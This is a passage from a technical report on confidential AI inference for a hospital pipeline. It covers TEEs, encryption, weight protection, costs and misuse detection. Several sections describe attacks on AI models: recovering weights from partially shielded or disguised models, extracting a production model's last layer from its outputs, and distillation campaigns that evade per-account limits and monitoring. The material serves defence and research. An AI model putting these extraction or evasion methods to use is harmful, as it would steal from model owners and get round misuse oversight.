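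At least five providers changed their caching after Gu, Li and colleagues contacted them, for example by no longer sharing caches between organisations. Anthropic now promises in *Prompt Caching (beta)* that organisations never share a cache, even for identical prompts. Google Cloud limits each cache for the Claude models it hosts to a single customer project, according to its *Prompt caching* page. Within one organisation, an employee could still test what a colleague had sent. Gu, Li and colleagues consider that risk slight because an organisation chooses its own members. But a hospital where physicians are not allowed to see the records of one another's patients would need separate caches inside its own account.

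## How are the model's weights protected in such a pipeline?

The pipeline has to protect the model's weights as well as the hospital's data. The model company keeps its 70 billion weights on graphics processors (GPUs) that belong to a cloud company. A leaked prompt exposes one patient, but a thief who copies the 140 GB of weights can run the model indefinitely, without its owner's restrictions.

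Others could copy a company's model in three ways. The cloud provider, or an intruder on its machines, could take the weights from memory or disk. A user could work out the weights from the messages of a privacy protocol, as researchers did with shuffled intermediate values for about $1 of queries. Or a customer could train another model on the original model's answers.

| Method | Stops theft by the operator or an intruder? | Stops leakage to the user through the protocol? | Stops copying through answers? |
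|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (HE) | No, the server normally computes with readable weights | Yes, if the server hides the traces that weights leave in the errors of an encrypted result | No |
| Secure multi-party computation (MPC) between user and model company | No, the company's machine holds readable weights | Yes, if the user follows the protocol | No |
| MPC with the weights shared among servers | Yes, unless the servers collude | Yes | No |
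| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Yes, except for physical attacks and hardware flaws | Yes | No |

HE protects only the hospital's data here. The server could encrypt the weights too, but the calculation would be slower, and someone other than the user would have to hold part of the decryption key. Secret-sharing the weights among several servers protects both sides but takes a lot of memory. If each share takes eight bytes, one set of shares for the model the hospital uses fills 560 GB. A three-server system like Puma, which gives each server two sets, would need 1.12 TB per server.

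### Releasing the key only to approved code

With a TEE, the cloud company never gets a readable copy of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the procedure:

1. The model company encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves a key service, and puts both encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine with a loader, a program that can fetch, decrypt and run any model. Anyone may inspect the loader's code, so it contains no secrets.
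3. The loader creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and gets an attestation report that includes the public key. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks the report. If the hardware is genuine and the loader is an approved version, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it with the loader's public key and sends it back.
5. The loader decrypts the data key and then the weights inside protected memory, and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

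Yin and Wang measured confidential transfers at 11.3 GB per second, so the last step would take at least 12 seconds for the hospital's model.

The hospital checks the same machine before sending a prompt. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls this mutual attestation, because the model company and the user each verify the machine before trusting it with their secret. Red Hat was developing an open-source version with the Tinfoil project. Both parties also need to inspect the loader, the hospital to check that it doesn't leak prompts and the model company to check that it doesn't leak weights.

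The key service can run in three places, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the model company's administrator account there could change the access policy and decrypt the weights. Running the key service on the model company's own machine avoids that, but the company has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. The key service can also run inside the TEE, so the master key never leaves protected memory. Some TEEs have no permanent protected storage, so the machine running the key service may have to stay on to keep the key.

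A log of every key release helps the company spot theft. For a dangerous model, the company can also keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. None of this helps if the company leaves a readable copy on the machines that trained the model, so it has to destroy that copy or train in a TEE as well.

Forged attestation reports, like those that TEE.fail made possible, can do more damage when they expose a model's weights than when they expose a user's prompt, because one successful forgery would be enough to steal the whole model. A key service that checked only the report's signature and measurement would send the forger the data key. The key service should therefore accept reports only from processors on a list that the model company keeps.

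### Models on a customer's own machines

The hospital might prefer to run the model in its own building so that no prompt leaves the premises. The model company would then have to protect its weights from the hospital's administrators. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that puts each program in its own small confidential virtual machine. A key service releases the decryption key after attestation, as it would in the cloud. The design also isolates the model company's software from the rest of the hospital's system, because the hospital can't be sure that the software is harmless.

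According to NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, the design doesn't fix bugs in the software inside the virtual machine, protect network connections or stop the customer from switching the machine off. The customer also has physical access to the machine, which attacks like TEE.fail depend on. A hospital has little reason to attack its supplier, but a rival AI company might pose as a customer to do so. The model company could require the loader to renew its permission every few hours. It could then cut off a customer it no longer trusts, but it couldn't recover weights the customer had already extracted.

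### Why shielding part of a model fails

Most personal computers and phones have no confidential GPU. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the price of an H100 as about $30,000 in June 2024, more than 15 times that of a powerful consumer GPU. Running the whole model in the main processor's TEE could make it 50 times slower. Many researchers have therefore tried to keep only the most sensitive part of a model in the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU.

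These designs can fail because most developers build a private model by training a public one further on their own data. An attacker can download the same public model, copy the private model's exposed weights into it, and make up for the missing ones with a little training.

Li and colleagues tested this attack on five designs, using image classifiers. The number of queries was below 1% of the size of the original training data. The table gives results for one of the 20 combinations of model and data, a ResNet18 network that sorts pictures into ten categories.

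| Design | What stays in the TEE | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, non-linear functions | 89.9% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the others disguised | 92.6% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear functions, with the other layers disguised | 91.6% |
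| TEESlice | Every part trained on private data, non-linear functions | 31.4% |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 19.9% |

Averaged over all 20 combinations, copies stolen from the five designs were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made when the TEE held the whole model. The ratio was 4.57 with no protection, so keeping part of the model in the TEE protected it very little.

TEESlice, the team's own design, reverses the usual order by separating the private parts from the public ones before training. The developer leaves a public model unchanged, adds small private parts, and trains only those. The TEE holds everything private, and the GPU gets only weights that anyone can download. Copies stolen from TEESlice were 1.32 times as accurate as copies stolen when the whole model was in the TEE. TEESlice ran roughly 20 times faster than the whole model in the TEE and lost almost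 no accuracy. Most of the tests used image models. On three text tasks with BART, an older language model, the stolen copies were 55.5% accurate on average, compared with 56.1% when the TEE held the whole model.

TEESlice suits a company that needs to protect only what it added to a public model. The hospital's supplier trained its own model, so there are no public weights to leave on the GPU.

#### Disguising the exposed weights

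Newer designs put disguised weights on the GPU and let the TEE correct the results. Some also mask the data. For example, suppose a layer multiplies by 7, the secret input is 12, and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. The TEE adds a random number, 358, and sends the GPU 370. The GPU returns 7 × 370 = 2,590, which reduces to 590. The TEE then subtracts 7 × 358 = 2,506, which reduces to 506, and gets the correct answer, 7 × 12 = 84.

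The TEE needs the 506 in advance, and calculating it for every new mask takes as much work as running the layer. To save work, some designs calculate a few masks at the start and mix them in random proportions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this is a form of key reuse. Mixtures of ten fixed lists of numbers can vary in only ten independent directions, even if each list has thousands of entries. An attacker who records enough requests can work out those directions and separate the masks from the data. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3-8B in about six minutes and scaled to models with 405 billion weights. It doesn't need a related public model, so the hospital's supplier would be vulnerable too.

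In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked five designs that shuffle the columns of a weight matrix, rescale them, or add simple masks. Rescaling a column of weights from (3, 4) to (6, 8) doesn't change its direction, so an attacker can match it with the most similar column in the public model. The other disguises also left most of the direction intact. Copies stolen with this method were about 90.5% accurate on average, compared with 91.1% when the attacker had full access to the weights and 62.5% when the whole model was in the TEE.

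Changing the disguise more often can even help the attacker, who can compare several disguised versions of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues proposed stronger disguises that reduced the stolen copies' accuracy to 62.2%, but they didn't adapt their attack to the new defence. The tests covered models with up to 1.5 billion weights on classification tasks. A company that needs to protect a valuable model should therefore keep all of it inside TEEs, including a GPU TEE.

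### Copying a model through its answers

Even if the pipeline protects the weights perfectly, the customer must be able to read the model's answers, which can in principle reveal some of the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial models this way in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

A language model's last layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a model has two internal numbers and four possible tokens. Its last layer might multiply the first number by (1, 0, 2, 1) and the second by (0, 1, 1, 3), then add the results. The internal numbers (1, 2) give the scores (1, 2, 4, 7), and (2, 1) gives (2, 1, 5, 5). Any other list of scores must be a combination of these two. For example, (3, 3) gives (3, 3, 9, 12), which is their sum. An attacker who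 collects enough lists can find how many internal numbers the model has by counting how many of the lists are independent. The attacker can also recover the last layer's weights from the lists, up to an unknown mathematical transformation.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which have hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, for less than $20. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. The services didn't return every token's score, but the attackers reconstructed the scores from the few probabilities returned and a setting that let customers raise or lower a token's score. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The last layer contains only about 1.5% of the weights in a model the size of Llama-3-70B.

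Encrypted inference can make this attack easy again. Some HE designs send the client the encrypted scores for all tokens, which it decrypts to choose the next one, so it doesn't have to reconstruct any scores. Choosing the token under encryption, as MOAI does, avoids this.

#### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities without recovering any of its weights. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that a few thousand queries, costing tens of dollars, can transfer a good deal of ability to a small model.

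Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to a US House committee that month, OpenAI said distillers had moved from collecting a model's written reasoning to combining generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training (quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). The same article notes that US developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission.

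In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies accused of distillation and describes resellers that hide where requests come from. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

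Model companies can make distillation less useful by rewriting the reasoning that their services show users. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this. The answers remain correct, but models trained on the rewritten text learn less. The rewriting can also leave a watermark that shows up later in the copied model. Defences that only change the output are generally not enough to prevent distillation, according to *DistillGuard*.

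Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. But distillers also buy conversation logs from people with legitimate accounts, which is much harder to stop.

### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

A private pipeline removes some of the evidence that model companies use to detect distillation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, the volume, structure and focus of the prompts revealed the distillation campaigns, and Anthropic traced them partly through IP addresses. If the prompts are encrypted, the company can't see their structure or focus. If it also uses a relay to hide where requests come from, as Apple, Google and Meta do, it can't see the addresses either.

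The conflict goes beyond distillation, since a company also needs to know whether customers are using its model to write malware or plan an attack. With an ordinary service, it can read a suspicious conversation and close the account.

#### A classifier inside the TEE

The company could run a second, smaller model inside the TEE to read each prompt and refuse forbidden requests, without any person seeing the text. The hospital would have to check what this classifier sends out, because even a single bit can reveal something. For example, a classifier that secretly flagged every prompt containing "warfarin" would tell the company which patients take it. If the classifier's weights are secret, the hospital can't detect this by reading its code, so the safest rule is to keep the verdict inside the TEE.

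That rule makes errors hard to correct. Suppose one request in 100,000 is misuse, and the classifier catches 99% of those requests but also flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag about 10 cases of misuse and 1,000 legitimate requests. Normally, employees could read the flagged conversations to tell which were misuse. In a private pipeline, the company has to either refuse all 1,010 requests or let the 10 cases of misuse through.

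A classifier that checks one prompt at a time will also miss most distillation, because each query looks legitimate to the company. To detect it, the TEE would have to keep records across requests and accounts, which conflicts with Apple's rule that servers keep no data after answering.

#### Limits on use

A provider can limit how often each account uses the model without reading any exchanges, and the US agencies' advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. But the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported averaged only about 670 per account. If 200 physicians each asked the hospital's assistant ten questions a day, and each question took six model calls, the assistant would call the model 12,000 times a day, so a limit strict enough to stop the distillers would block the hospital first.

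*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes judging defences by how many queries an attacker can make and how many different prompts it has. A per-account limit restricts only the number of queries, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. It therefore works best when accounts are hard to get, for example because the company verifies each customer's identity. A hospital can easily prove its identity, and the company could then give it a high limit.

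The company can check customers' identities without learning who sends each request. It can issue each verified customer a fixed number of digital tokens, signed so that it can't recognise the tokens later. Each request uses up one token.

#### Counts with added noise

The TEE could also count the requests in certain categories and release only the totals, with a little random noise added to hide any one user's contribution. A sudden rise in requests for step-by-step reasoning would show that a campaign was under way, but not which accounts were responsible. Counts for each account would be more useful to the company but would reveal more about each customer.

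All three checks need different methods when the model runs under MPC or HE:

| Check | Under MPC | Under HE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The servers run it on the shares of the prompt that the main model uses, and reveal only the verdict or the refusal | Only the user can decrypt the verdict, so the server multiplies the answer by a hidden 1 or 0, and a forbidden request returns zeros |
| Limit on use | No change, since the servers can count requests | No change |
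| Noisy counts | Each server adds up its shares of the verdicts and a share of the noise, and the servers reveal only the total | The server can't add up verdicts from different users, because each user has a separate key |

When the user's computer is one of the parties in MPC, the protocol must also be secure against a malicious user, since someone trying to distill the model has a strong incentive to deviate from it. Rewriting the model's reasoning, as Ma and colleagues do, would require generating the text twice, and MPC is too slow to make that practical.

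The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. The company could do this in a private pipeline using account data alone, but a physician wrongly flagged as a distiller could get worse advice about a patient without any sign that something was wrong. A visible refusal would be safer for medical customers.

Identity checks, usage limits and a classifier that can only refuse requests would probably be enough for a verified hospital. A service open to anyone would face a harder choice, because every check that identifies a bad customer also reveals something about the others.

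### Proving which model answered

The hospital may have tested the model on clinical questions before buying it. The company could later switch to a smaller model to save money, and the answers might look just as fluent. Ordinary attestation wouldn't reveal the switch, because it measures the loader, and that measurement is the same whichever model the loader runs.

The loader can solve this by hashing the weights and adding the hash to the attestation report. In the toy version of measured boot, the running value after the model server started was 934. If the hash of the weights is 250, the next value is 934 × 31 + 250 = 29,204, which becomes 204. Weights with the hash 251 would give 205. The company publishes the expected value, and the hospital's program refuses any machine that reports a different one. Omega already includes a hash of the model in its reports.

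The hospital can use the hash to check that it is using the same file as before, without seeing the weights. The hash doesn't measure how well the model performs, so someone has to test the model and publish the results with the hash. An outside auditor could do this on a machine that reports the same value. The company would also need to include its system prompt, which can change the answers as much as new weights can. If the company updates the model every week, the hospital has to decide each time whether to accept the new hash.

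MPC and HE normally don't prove which weights produced an answer, so the server could use any weights. The company would have to commit to a hash of its weights and prove that each answer came from the weights matching that hash, which would add to the already large amount of computation.

### How this compares with RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for protecting weights comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It defines five levels according to the attackers that a company can withstand. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs).

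| Level | Strongest attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed hacking groups |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority for them |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 where it is available. The TEE has to resist physical attack, create and keep the encryption keys itself, and run only audited and signed code. Today's server TEEs don't resist physical attack, as TEE.fail demonstrated. The hospital's supplier could use them to protect its weights from a cloud company's administrators, but it couldn't claim SL4 on that basis.

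RAND extended the approach in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the know-how behind AI systems and sets out 44 kinds of attack and its own five security levels. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, so a thief may need only a short conversation to get it, which encrypting the weights does not prevent.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turn SL5, the highest of RAND's original security levels, into detailed requirements. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion, and they want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their design keeps the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" on a network with no outside connections. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on the main processor's TEE for part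 of their protection.

Under this draft, a model at SL5 could not answer the hospital's questions, because the standard covers only development, training and use inside the company. The standard also requires hardware that limits how much data can leave a weight enclave. At 10 KB per second, copying the hospital's 140 GB model would take about 162 days. That rate would allow about seven 300-token answers per second, at 1,350 bytes each. A service that sent 1,000 such answers per second would need 1.35 MB per second, enough to copy the weights in 29 hours.

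Protecting the user's privacy makes such a limit harder to apply. A reply padded to hide its length takes up 36,000 bytes in the 20-second stream described earlier, so a limit of 10 KB per second would allow only one every 3.6 seconds. Encryption also hides the replies from any monitor outside the TEE, which couldn't distinguish an answer for the hospital from a piece of stolen weights.

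## How slow and how expensive is each design, and when does each make sense?

The hospital's question about fluconazole takes about 25 seconds to answer if the model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), compared with 15 seconds without protection. Under homomorphic encryption (HE) or secure multi-party computation (MPC), it takes hours. Nobody has timed the whole task, so these totals combine measurements from separate papers. Some figures below are measured, some are scaled up from a smaller test, and the rest are assumptions.

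### Adding up the six steps

The task consists of two searches of the records, two searches of the library, two tool calls and six model calls. If the model's host keeps the KV cache, the model reads about 10,000 tokens in total. It writes about 550 tokens, in five short requests and a 300-token answer.

| Part of the task | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model, no protection | 13 s | Assumed: reads 5,000 tokens per second, writes 50 |
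| Model on a confidential GPU | 15.3 s | Scaled: 15% less throughput, as the Mozilla team measured with a smaller model |
| Model under HE, eight GPUs | 5.4 hours | Scaled from models with 7 to 8 billion weights |
| Model under MPC, two GPUs | 8.5 hours | Scaled from LLaMA-7B |
| Attestation, once per session | 4 s | Measured: 2 to 6 s |
| Two tool calls | 2 s | Assumed |
| One ordinary search | 0.1 s | Assumed |
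| One search in an enclave, through ORAM | 1.2 s | Measured: Opal's answering time without its model calls |
| One private search of the library, with the text | 1.3 s | Scaled from Amora and SimplePIR |
| One search of the records on the hospital's computer, with the text through ORAM | 0.3 s | Calculated for an assumed connection of 100 megabits per second |
| One search of the library under MPC | 89 s | Scaled from Pisces |

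The HE estimate starts from TurboFHE's 21.6 seconds for 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B. The hospital's text is 78 times as long and its model has 8.75 times as many weights, so reading takes about 4.1 hours. Scaled up in the same way, writing takes another 1.3 hours at the 1 second per token in the later slides by Park and colleagues, or 44 hours at the 33 seconds per token in their paper. For writing, going from four to eight processors cut the time per layer for each output token only from 1.18 to 1.03 seconds.

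Ma and colleagues used MPC to run LLaMA-7B on 32 tokens in 6.5 seconds and on 64 tokens in 8.9 seconds. A straight line through these two points gives about 0.075 seconds per input token and 4 seconds per output token. If time grows in proportion to model size, a model ten times as large would need 2.1 hours to process the hospital's text and 6.4 hours to generate the replies.

Both estimates are probably too low, because part of the work in attention grows with the square of the text's length. When Ma and colleagues gave BERT-base four times as much text, its traffic rose sevenfold. Neither estimate includes the extra memory a 70-billion-weight model needs. Ma and colleagues also normally treat the weights as public.

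| Design | Four searches | Model | Whole task | Network traffic | GPU rent at an assumed $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.4 s | 13 s | 15 s | Under 1 MB | 1 cent |
| 1. Client in the middle, model in an enclave | 3.2 s | 15.3 s | 25 s | About 10 MB | 1 cent |
| 1. Client in the middle, model under HE | 3.2 s | 5.4 hours | 5.4 hours | Up to 36 GB | $130 |
| 2. Enclaves over ORAM | 4.8 s | 15.3 s | 26 s | Under 1 MB | 1 cent |
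| 3. Shares throughout | 3 minutes | 8.5 hours | 8.5 hours | About 138 TB, nearly all of it keys | $51, plus the keys |
| 4. Mixture | 5.0 s | 15.3 s | 26 s | About 5 MB | 1 cent |

In the hardware designs, the model takes about 60% of the time and the searches take less than 20%, so a faster private search would hardly shorten the wait. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* found the same in a real pipeline. Its protected search added between 0.12 and 0.57 seconds to a search and answer that took 5.75 seconds unprotected, though the test covered only 25,657 documents and used a very fast connection. Attesting once a day instead of once per task would save the hospital more time than a better search protocol. Padding the model's replies to hide their length would add about 5 seconds.

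In the cryptographic designs, the model takes more than 99% of the time. The third design also needs a fresh set of the dealer's keys for each run. Ma and colleagues needed 134 GB of keys for 64 tokens. Each additional token took about 1.4 GB, so reading the hospital's text with a model ten times as large would require 138 TB. At an assumed one cent per gigabyte, delivering the keys would cost about $1,380 per question, far more than the GPUs.

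The difference grows with use. If 200 physicians each ask ten questions a day, the model needs 8.5 hours on one confidential GPU, which the hospital could rent around the clock for $72 a day. Under homomorphic encryption, the same 2,000 questions would need about 3,600 GPUs running continuously.

Kaviani and colleagues give a fuller account of Opal's costs. They estimate that serving a million users would cost $5.21 million a year, or about $5 per user. Of the total, $1.40 million pays for enclaves and storage, and the rest pays for running the language and embedding models. They highlight that Opal's infrastructure costs a fifteenth as much as the secure baseline's. With the models included, Opal costs a little over a fifth as much as the baseline.

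A TEE on an ordinary processor can be cheaper than a confidential GPU, but probably not for an agent. Chrapek and colleagues found that the GPU cost up to twice as much per token for a 7-billion-weight model with few simultaneous requests. Doubling the input length turned the processor's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage, and the hospital's agent uses long prompts.

Extra security software doesn't have to slow the model further. *EnclaveX* (2026) handles attestation for a model on NVIDIA's H200 GPUs and ran the model as fast as a plain confidential virtual machine.

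### Why published figures do not add up

The totals above are rough partly because each paper measures something different.

| System | Published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PILLAR (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.098 s per search | Sending the collection to the client beforehand |
| FuseFSS (Ma and colleagues) | 8.9 s for 64 tokens | 134 GB of keys and the 5.1 s needed to generate them |
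| Llama-2-7B under HE (Park and colleagues) | 33 s per output token | Choosing the next token; the team timed one layer and multiplied by 32 |
| Opal (Kaviani and colleagues) | 2.32 s per question | Waiting behind other users; one client sent ten questions in a row |

*P²RAG* (2026), a system for private document search, excludes the private fetching of documents from its comparison with earlier work and measures it separately. A paper's best speed and best accuracy can also come from different settings. The most accurate version of PILLAR-Tree scored 0.318 on the MS MARCO ranking test, while the fastest scored 0.248.

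Some papers calculate time per token by dividing the time for a batch of prompts by the number of tokens in it. Park and colleagues cite an earlier HE system, NEXUS, that took 52 seconds per token when measured this way. A physician with one question would wait much longer than 52 seconds per token.

The network can affect MPC's speed more than anything else. Ma and colleagues ran BERT-base in 1.15 seconds with one GPU per server, but they project 9.9 seconds over a connection with a 4-millisecond round trip. Their formula implies about 1,100 rounds of messages, so the 50-millisecond round trip that Nguyen and colleagues assumed for PILLAR would raise the time to about a minute. Adding PILLAR's time to the 1.15 seconds would not give the speed of a real system, because the two times assume different networks.

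Al Badawi and colleagues propose the Private LLM Card System, a standard format for reporting the configuration and results of language models that run under HE. Papers in this field differ in how they arrange numbers in ciphertexts, how far they alter the model, which hardware and software they use, and which results they report. The common format is meant to let readers compare systems and other teams repeat the tests.

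When comparing speeds, it matters most whether each system runs the standard model on a fully encrypted prompt, because systems that don't can look much faster. Park and colleagues, for example, leave most of the prompt unencrypted. A card for a whole agent would also have to state the network, the setup, the number of users served at once and what each observer learns.

### At most two out of three

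In July 2026, Yaluhin (2026) reviewed both halves of the pipeline in *Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The review scores each method on performance, on utility (how good the answers remain) and on how well its protection fits the threat. It sorts the methods into five families and finds that none meets more than two of the three criteria. ChainSafe's *Privacy in LLMs*, a summary from Yaluhin's employer, describes the main drawbacks:

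| Family | How it protects the data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| MPC and HE | Computes on shares or encrypted numbers | 10 to 1,000 times slower |
| Trusted hardware | Runs the model in an enclave | Scarce, expensive chips, and trust in their maker |
| Fixed disguise | Scrambles tokens and weights with one secret | An observer can undo it by counting common tokens |
| Differential privacy | Adds random noise to the text or the answer | Worse answers |
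| Hybrid | Keeps a small core in an enclave and sends masked work to an ordinary GPU | Constant traffic between the two |

Trusted hardware is fast and gives exact answers, but Yaluhin does not rate it as meeting all three criteria because every scheme in the review ignores side channels, such as timing and memory traffic. Enclaves are especially exposed to leaks through these channels.

ChainSafe's figure for cryptography seems too optimistic for large models. The HE estimate above is about 1,500 times slower than the unprotected model, even with eight GPUs instead of one. Al Badawi and colleagues estimate a slowdown of about 10,000 times. ChainSafe's estimate for search, which is seconds with a million documents, is too high. Amora and PILLAR, both published after the review, search collections of about that size or larger in a fraction of a second.

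Yaluhin also concludes that no design yet keeps a pipeline confidential from query to answer, but Opal, published three months before the review, appears to do so. Neither the review's abstract nor ChainSafe's summary mentions Opal, so it is unclear whether Yaluhin considered it. Yaluhin calls private search through knowledge graphs the least developed area, and Opal performs such a search inside its enclave.

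The two claims are compatible if they use different standards. Opal's proof excludes side channels, and by Yaluhin's standard a design that ignores them doesn't fit the threat. If the review only means that nobody has joined private search to private inference, Opal is a counterexample. The distinction matters for a hospital if whoever runs the servers could and would mount a side-channel attack.

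### Three choices

A private user who wants an assistant to search the web can't rely on private information retrieval (PIR) alone, because the client would have to download a new hint of a hundred megabytes or more whenever the index changed, and a web index changes all the time. PIR suits collections that change slowly, such as an encyclopedia. For everything else, the best choice today is an assistant in attested enclaves, like Apple's Private Cloud Compute, that sends its web searches through a relay run by another company. The user has to trust the chip makers and the people who inspect the published software, and also trust the relay and the search engine not to pool what they know. The search engine still receives the text of each query, so the assistant should leave out names and other personal details.

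A hospital with its own records should put its own computer in the middle and run the proprietary model on a confidential GPU. Each question takes about 25 seconds, as fast as the other hardware designs, and uses about one cent of GPU time. The search program, which handles far more records than the model does, stays outside the rented enclave. The hospital doesn't have to trust the library or the company that stores its encrypted records to keep its secrets, but it does have to trust Intel or AMD, NVIDIA, and the software in the enclave, and to trust a cloud company not to open its own servers. The laboratory and the interaction checker still receive whatever data their tools need.

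Andreoletti and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Prem AI, likewise favour trusted hardware for now, and expect the next step to be designs that add cryptography to it. A hospital that can't accept having to trust the hardware should run an open model in its own building, even if the answers are somewhat worse, because it then has to trust only its own staff and equipment.

A company whose model runs on a customer's machines doesn't need the private searches, because the customer's documents never leave the customer's network. The task would take about 18 seconds. The company should keep all of its weights inside a confidential GPU and release the key only to processors on its list. It has to trust the chip makers and the customer, who has physical access to the machine. The customer has to trust the company's software with its documents, but it can limit the risk by blocking all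 of that software's outside connections except the one to the key service. If losing the weights would ruin the company, it should host the model itself, which would put the customer in the same position as the hospital.
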